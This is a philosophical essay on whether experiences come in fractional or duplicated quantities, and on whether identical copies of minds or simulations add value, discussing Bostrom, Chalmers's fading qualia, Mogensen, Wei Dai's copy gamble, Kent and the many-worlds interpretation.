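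They distinguish two kinds of in-between case. The number of subjects is intermediate if it is, say, exactly 0.3589, with nothing vague about it. It is indeterminate if it is neither determinately zero nor determinately one. (Indeterminacy of this kind is different from having a blurry experience. As Schwitzgebel's *Borderline consciousness* (2023) points out, you may be able to picture a speckled hen without picturing how many speckles it has, but that is a vague content, and the claim about borderline cases goes further.)

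Bostrom needs the number to be fractional, but Schwitzgebel and Nelson are less sure about fractions than about indeterminacy. They defend only the claim that one or the other occurs. They report that philosophers tend to accept indeterminacy more readily, and they admit it is not obvious what could make a system 0.8 of a subject rather than some other fraction. But they also say they have never seen a well-developed naturalistic argument against fractional subjects.

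The gate in Bostrom's example outputs 1 with probability 0.99 when it should output 1, and with probability 0.01 when it should output 0. The difference, 0.98, is one reasonable measure of how far the output depends on the input. Another is the amount of information the output carries about the right answer, which is about 0.92 of a bit if the right answer is equally often 0 and 1. Both measures are 1 for a perfect gate and 0 for a random one, and both vary smoothly in between. That is all Bostrom requires, so nothing in his argument favours either measure. If some gates are worse than others, one would also have to decide whether the average or the worst gate matters. The argument from the lack of a sharp cut-off supports *some* gradual change, but it does not show that there is a fact about which fraction is right.

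Schwitzgebel and Nelson also reply to the complaint that nobody can conceive of part of a subject. They say the demand to imagine one is contradictory, because there is no one determinate thing it is like to be a borderline subject, and so nothing definite to imagine. They cite Bostrom for a similar view, but he could not give this reply. On his account, 0.3 of a pain feels exactly like a whole one, so it is easy to imagine.

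A single fraction also stops being useful when the minds are not exact copies. Schwitzgebel and Nelson describe an AI system orbiting a planet and 200 robot bodies on the surface, each with its own processors. If the links between them are dense enough and of the right kind, the whole system is plausibly one subject. If the links are sparse, there are 200 subjects, or 201 if the orbiting system is conscious too. There may be cases in between that are neither one subject nor 201. Saying that such a case has 101 subjects would wrongly suggest something like 101 ordinary people. The robots might also differ in how closely they are connected to the orbiting system, so a list of values or a diagram might describe the situation better than any single number.

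Bostrom keeps the quality of the experience fixed. He doesn't use infants, animals or people going under anaesthesia as examples of fractional experience, because the quality of experience changes in all these cases and it isn't obvious that the quantity does.

### Fading qualia

Bostrom uses the idea of fractional quantities of experience against a well-known argument by the philosopher David Chalmers. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995) ("qualia" are the felt qualities of experience), Chalmers defends the principle that any two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same kind of experience, whatever they are made of. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that the principle is false and that a silicon copy of your brain, called Robot, has no experience. A surgeon could then turn you into Robot by replacing your neurons one at a time with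 chips that do the same job.

You are at a basketball game, seeing bright red and yellow uniforms and hearing a roaring crowd. Your experience either vanishes suddenly at some replacement or fades gradually. Chalmers rejects a sudden disappearance because it would need a break in the laws of nature unlike any we know, at a point that seems arbitrary. If your experience fades, someone halfway along, called Joe, sees a tepid pink and hears a distant rumble. Joe's brain works just as yours did, so he still talks about the bright uniforms and complains about the noise. He is rational and paying attention, but he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences. Chalmers finds this implausible too, and concludes that Robot is probably conscious.

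John Searle had suggested that someone in Joe's position would realise with horror that he was going blind while his voice went on calmly describing what was in front of him. Chalmers replies that nothing in the system could produce this horror, because the remaining neurons work as they always did and the chips do what the neurons they replaced did.

Bostrom proposes that Joe's experience could fade in quantity alone. Red stays bright red and the crowd stays loud, but there is less and less of the experience. Joe then has nothing to notice and makes no mistake about what his experience is like. Bostrom says this removes one argument for Chalmers's principle but does not show the principle to be false.

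In the lucky computer, the quantity of experience fell because the parts were unreliable, but Chalmers's chips are as reliable as the neurons they replace. So if Joe has less experience than you, it must be because silicon contributes less than neurons do. Bostrom gives no reason to think so, and he may not believe it himself, since he assumes that a suitable computer would have experiences. But he only needs it to be possible, because Chalmers's argument depends on having ruled out every way experience could disappear.

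### Mogensen's objection and the last neuron

Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, objects that Bostrom has not said how the series ends. If losing quantity never changes the character of the experience, Robot still has the experience at the end and is conscious, which is what Chalmers wanted to prove. If the character survives only until the final step, a vivid experience disappears suddenly when the last neuron is replaced. Chalmers had already dismissed sudden disappearance, and Bostrom did not challenge that.

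Bostrom's paper does not answer this, but one can construct an answer for him. Suppose the quantity of experience is proportional to the number of neurons not yet replaced, and take Chalmers's round figure of a hundred billion neurons. Each replacement, including the last, then removes one hundred-billionth of an experience. The quantity falls smoothly to zero, which requires no break in any law of nature. The end point is not arbitrary either, because it comes when the neurons run out. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), Chalmers argues that one could always replace the crucial component bit by bit and ask again when the experience vanishes. On this proposal, the last hundred-billionth would also disappear bit by bit. Similarly, the water in a draining bath can stay equally warm until the last drop has gone, without any sudden change in the laws of heat.

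Chalmers would still call this a sudden disappearance, because he uses the name for any case in which all the distinctions in an experience last until they vanish together. But his reasons for finding sudden disappearance incredible do not apply here, so the reply succeeds if quantity of experience is a real magnitude. That is a lot to assume, because a silicon brain with a single neuron left would have to experience the whole basketball game, including every colour and shout, in a minute amount. Nobody would believe this unless they were already convinced that experience comes in fractions, so the reply defends Bostrom's view without giving anyone a reason to adopt it.

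Mogensen prefers to appeal to vagueness. Suppose that a vivid experience is a certain large-scale pattern of brain activity. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it counts as a pattern of *brain* activity. He compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace it with gold, one tiny piece at a time. At some stage it is indeterminate whether there is a bronze of Aristotle on the pedestal, but there is definitely no bronze of anybody else. Similarly, it is indeterminate whether Joe has your vivid experience, but he definitely has no other. Since it is not determinately true that Joe is conscious at all, he is not a conscious person who is wrong about his own mind. We also cannot truly say of any particular replacement that the experience was there before it and gone after it.

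On Bostrom's account, it is fully true that Joe sees bright red, but there is less of this experience than before. Mogensen can say that it is less true that Joe sees bright red, without making any claim about the amount of experience. If Joe has a headache, Bostrom's view implies that there is a definite smaller quantity of pain to worry about, while on Mogensen's view there may be no fact about whether there is any pain.

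Some philosophers think that every vague word has a sharp boundary that nobody can locate. They would have to accept that the experience vanishes at one particular replacement, and Mogensen tries to make this less alarming. He imagines writing a sentence about someone's bright yellow socks over and over, pressing more and more lightly with the pencil. The writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay just as bright until there is no sentence left. This is close to the defense Bostrom needs, and it suggests that the objection to him is less that he accepts sudden disappearance than that he doesn't defend it.

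The order of the replacements is a harder problem for both of them. If the surgeon replaces all the neurons for vision first, it seems that Joe should lose his sight, keep his hearing and not notice the loss. Mogensen avoids this conclusion by assuming that the parts of an experience are conscious only as parts of a larger whole. On that assumption, replacing the visual neurons makes it less clear whether the whole pattern is brain activity, but does not by itself remove vision. He admits that the assumption is controversial, though he notes that Chalmers accepts a similar view about experience.

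Bostrom would need to hold that the quantity of experience falls evenly across the whole stream, wherever the chips go in. Otherwise the quantity of Joe's vision could fall to zero while his hearing was untouched, a change in quality that Joe ought to notice. But in Case 1 Bostrom allowed one fragment of the stream to double without the rest.

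## A hundred identical simulations and the value of extra copies

Even if two identical brains have two experiences, the second may not add as much value as the first. Bostrom argues that there are two experiences, but concluding that two pains are twice as bad as one requires a further premise, such as the utilitarian view that the value of a world is the sum of the pleasures and pains in it. Similarly, 0.3 of a pain is 30% as bad as a whole one only if badness is proportional to quantity.

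The ethical argument for Duplication already relies on part of this premise. If a second identical pain made the world no worse, copying a brain in pain would do no harm on either view, and Bostrom's objection to Unification would apply equally to Duplication. So he has to assume that the second pain matters to some degree, but not that it matters as much as the first. *Are multiple uploads equivilant to extra life?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts his argument but leaves open whether to pay more for two identical simulations of oneself than for one.

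### Wei Dai's gamble

Wei Dai, whom Bostrom thanks for comments on his paper, described a case that tests whether people value copies additively. Dai's *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* (2009), also on LessWrong, supposes that all of humanity lives in a computer simulation. A hundred identical, deterministic copies of it are running in step in different places. The organisation that runs them has almost no money left. It was about to pick one of two options at random, but a being called Omega lets you choose instead. Under option A, the organisation shuts down 99 copies and keeps the last one running until the universe ends. Under option B, it stakes its remaining money on a fair bet at 99 to 1. If it wins, it can keep all 100 copies running, and if it loses, it has to shut them all down.

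Option A leaves one copy for certain. Option B leaves 100 copies with probability 0.01 and none with probability 0.99, so the expected number is also one. A utilitarian who gives every copy full value is therefore indifferent between the two. Dai prefers A and guesses that most people would too, because extra identical copies seem to add little as long as one lives on. Dai calls this intuition "identical copy immortality".

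Preferring A commits you only to the weaker claim that 100 copies together are worth less than 100 times as much as one. If they were worth 90 times as much, B would have an expected value of 0.9 and A would still be better, even though the extra copies would be worth nearly as much, on average, as the first.

The preference may show even less than that. As one commenter pointed out, your own simulation has a 1% chance of surviving under either option, while the chance that *some* copy survives is 100% under A and 1% under B. If you suspect that the survival of a copy might matter, you may as well choose A, since your own chance is the same either way. One could test whether people are only breaking a tie by raising the chance of winning the bet to 2%, so that B left two copies on average. People who were only breaking a tie would then switch to B, while those who cared mainly that one copy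 survived would stay with A.

The equal 1% chances also count against one commenter's explanation that the preference comes from self-interest. Self-interest favours A only if you already regard a copy's survival as more or less your own.

### Doubt about the number, or a view about value

Another commenter, from the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed at Oxford, brought up Bostrom's paper. Dai then asked whether the preference for A came entirely from a partial belief in Unification, or also from an ethical view that two identical streams of experience are not twice as valuable as one.

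Even a partial belief in Unification would be enough to favor A. Suppose you think Unification has a 10% chance of being true, and you value experiences additively. If Duplication is true, both options are worth one stream of experience. If Unification is true, A is still worth one, but B is worth only 0.01, because winning the bet preserves 100 copies of a single stream. The expected value of A is therefore 1, and that of B is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.901. To detect a separate ethical view, you would have to ask people to assume Duplication and see whether they still chose A.

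Some people would choose A for reasons unrelated to copying. One commenter preferred it out of risk aversion, as many people prefer a certain sum to a 1% chance of a hundred times as much. Another replied that people are risk-averse about money because their first $100 is worth more to them than their last, so the first commenter would have to explain why the first simulation is worth more than the hundredth, which was the original question. That is a good reply to this version of risk aversion. But if the 100 simulations contained entirely different people, many of us would probably still save one world for certain rather than accept a 99% chance of losing them all, and our reason couldn't be that the worlds are identical.

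Not everyone prefers A. Thirteen years later, one reader thought B was obviously right because A guarantees 99 deaths, while B offers a chance of saving everyone.

A more sceptical commenter replied that our intuitions evolved where nobody could be copied, so we should not trust them much here. The commenter then imagined that somebody else is running another 50 copies whose survival is assured, which makes indifference between A and B look more reasonable. The commenter also suggested that some copies surely survive somewhere in a large enough multiverse anyway, and tested this reasoning with an option C, in which the organisation switches everything off and spends the money on a good time. Since C still seemed worse than A and B, the commenter concluded that indifference between A and B was counterintuitive but correct.

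The 50 extra copies are a problem for the view that only the first copy matters, since A, B and C would then be equally good. They are much less of a problem for the view that each further copy adds a little less value. Suppose, for illustration, that the value of a number of copies is its square root. In the original case, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.1, so A is ten times as good. With 50 copies already safe, A adds about 0.070 and B about 0.052. The gap has nearly closed, as the commenter's intuition suggests it should, even though each further copy still adds less value.

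### Copies in pain

Dai's intuition is much less appealing when the copies are suffering. Suppose that each of the 100 simulations contains one person in constant agony, and that you can stop 99 of them but not the last. If extra copies hardly matter, stopping the 99 achieves almost nothing, and you should cure a stranger's headache instead. One of Dai's commenters accepted something like this, arguing that 50 copies of a tortured mind are no different from one because the rest are redundant information. Surely few people would choose to cure the headache. This resembles the case of Alice, Bob and Carol, where matching people's pains was supposed to make things better.

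Perhaps repeated pleasures count for less while repeated pains count in full. We may value good lives partly for their variety, but nobody thinks torture is less bad for being monotonous. This would not undermine Bostrom's ethical argument, because his example involves pain.

However, the asymmetry has an odd consequence for ordinary lives, which contain both pleasure and pain. Suppose a life has 10 units of pleasure and 6 of pain, and in every repeat pleasure counts for half while pain counts in full. The first run adds 4 to the value of the world and each later run subtracts 1, so by the sixth run the total is negative. Repeating a life well worth living enough times would make it bad overall, even though nobody living it would be any worse off.

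### Repeating a life

The physicist Adrian Kent states the ethical view most clearly in *Replication Ethics* (2019). He imagines that doctors can scan the brains of dying 21-year-olds and continue their lives as computer emulations. You can run the same life N times for one patient, or run one life each for N patients. The emulations are conscious and enjoy equally good lives, but they have no effect on the outside world, so the only reason to run them is the value of the lives themselves. Scanning one brain and copying the file is presumably cheaper than scanning N brains. If values simply add up, you should therefore run one patient's life N times.

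Kent separates two intuitions against repeating the same simulation. Replication inferiority is the view that N runs of one life are worth less than N different lives. Replication futility is the stronger view that they are worth no more than a single run. He points out that one can consistently accept both futility and Duplication, the view that the repeats are distinct lives with their own experiences. According to futility, once the universe contains a life, running it again adds nothing, even for the person who lives it. One can also reach futility through Unification, the view that the repeats amount to one life. Kent notes that it is hard even to say whether a computer with divisible wires is running a program once or several times.

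Kent leans towards inferiority. A universe with a billion identical emulations seems to him less interesting, and less good to have created, than one with a billion different people. He also says that if someone promised him an extra year of life, he would feel little added gratitude on hearing that the same year would run again elsewhere. He recognises that the usual explanation for diminishing value, that people tire of things such as oranges as they have more of them, does not apply to emulations that don't remember earlier runs. He also suggests that it may be unjust to give one patient N lives and the others none, but that is a reason to share lives out, not to think the second run worthless.

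Futility is hard to accept once you grant that the lives are distinct. If two simulations run side by side, neither comes first, so nothing marks either as the worthless one. Defenders of Futility have to say that value belongs to the kind of life and not to the particular people living it. That is reasonable to say about novels, but stranger to say about people, each of whom is enjoying the life in question, and stranger still about people in pain.

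Kent also argues that the discount can't stop at exact copies. Suppose a life is repeated exactly, except that a glitch briefly changes the shade of one pixel in the person's visual field. If an exact repeat adds nothing, this one must add almost nothing, or else the changed pixel would be worth a whole life. The discount therefore requires a measure of how similar two lives are, and by that measure some existing people might count as partly redundant. Kent warns against using the idea this way and thinks it plausible that any two living people are different enough for the discount not to apply. Full additive value has the advantage of needing no such measure.

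### Copies and the many-worlds interpretation

*The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds*, a LessWrong essay by the user tobyc, argues that the Ignore-Copies view conflicts with the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, or at least with the most appealing ways of explaining probability in it. On the Ignore-Copies view, the number of physical copies of an experience is not well defined and so can't matter.

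Suppose an experimenter measures a particle, and quantum mechanics gives outcome 0 a probability of 2/3 and outcome 1 a probability of 1/3. These probabilities come from the Born rule, which squares the size of each outcome's coefficient in the particle's state. On the many-worlds interpretation, both outcomes happen, and the experimenter sees 0 in one branch of the world and 1 in another. Since nothing is random on this interpretation, it is unclear what the 2/3 is a probability of.

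Charles Sebens and Sean Carroll answer that, just after the measurement, two copies of the experimenter are in the same conscious state. Neither copy has seen the result, so each can wonder which branch they are in. Sebens and Carroll argue that the Born rule is the rational way to divide their confidence between the branches. But if there is no fact about how many copies there are, the question "which copy am I?" makes no sense, and their explanation fails.

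The physicist David Deutsch proposed a different explanation, based on rational choice instead of uncertainty. Tobyc applies its steps to 12 ordinary computers that have the same experience, and asks whether it is better to reward eight of them or six.

In one game, six computers get one prize and six others get another. We assume that raising both prizes by some amount raises the game's value by that amount, that turning gains into losses reverses the sign of its value, and that it doesn't matter which six get which prize. The game is then worth the average of the two prizes, so giving six computers x and the rest nothing is worth x/2. With further steps, we can show that a game with three groups of four is also worth the average of its prizes.

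In the next case, eight computers receive x and the other four receive nothing. The eight then play a second game, in which four of them gain y and four lose y. The second game is worth nothing to them, so adding it should not change the overall value. There are now three groups of four, with prizes of x + y, x − y and 0, and the average prize is 2x/3. The same reasoning that was supposed to produce a probability of 2/3 in the quantum case therefore implies that rewarding eight computers is better than rewarding six.

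Someone who ignores copies has to reject this, since both cases contain one rewarded experience and one unrewarded one. They can object that the second game is not neutral, because on their view the eight computers share one experience until that game splits it into two. But then they can hardly accept the matching step in Deutsch's argument.

Tobyc concludes that one might give up many-worlds, Ignore-Copies, or both, or look for a better derivation of the Born rule, and still takes the last option seriously. Tobyc also agreed with a commenter who raised another problem. If you fill a computer's memory with quantum random noise and run it as a program, then under many-worlds every program that fits in the memory runs in some branch. Anyone who ignores copies would then have to say that nothing we do changes which experiences exist, as in Bostrom's infinite universe.

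The conflict bears on Dai's question because it affects Unification much more than Kent's view. If repeats are distinct lives of no added value, the people living them can still wonder which one is theirs. A defender of Unification could reply by giving experiences weights, as Marchal did, though tobyc thinks such weights would be mysterious to someone who ignores copies. Counting copies doesn't produce the Born rule either. The experimenter has one copy for each of the two outcomes, which suggests probabilities of one half, and there is no well-defined way to count branches in general. The many-worlds interpretation needs a weight that can take any value between 0 and 1.

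### Bostrom's later work with Shulman

Bostrom later returned to counting copies in work with Carl Shulman, his colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that digital minds could reproduce so fast that they soon outnumbered humans, which would strengthen the digital minds' collective claims. A footnote leaves it unclear whether an exact copy would be a new person or another instance of the same one. In another footnote, they suggest that a larger mind could contain "a greater amount" of pleasure that was already as intense as possible. This is close to Bostrom's 2006 idea of quantity, but they don't discuss fractions of an experience.

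Bostrom and Shulman (2023) are more explicit in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*. They propose that, other things being equal, two runs of a program produce "twice as much" conscious experience as one. In a footnote, they specify that the runs must be independent and that the additional experience has exactly the same character. This is Duplication applied to computers, but they do not claim in this proposition that twice as much experience is worth twice as much.

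Bostrom and Shulman also propose that the quantity of experience is a matter of degree in several respects, potentially including the number of copies, the number of repetitions, how unambiguously a system implements a computation, and quantum amplitude. The computer with unreliable gates illustrates ambiguous implementation, but they offer no way to measure the ambiguity. The Born rule squares the magnitude of a branch's amplitude to give its weight, and a computation might involve more experience in a branch with greater weight. They offer all these propositions "very tentatively" and say they are not ready to endorse them with confidence.

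Neither text treats the number of copies as deciding how much political power they should have. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that if people could duplicate themselves at will, someone who did so might have to share one vote with all their copies.
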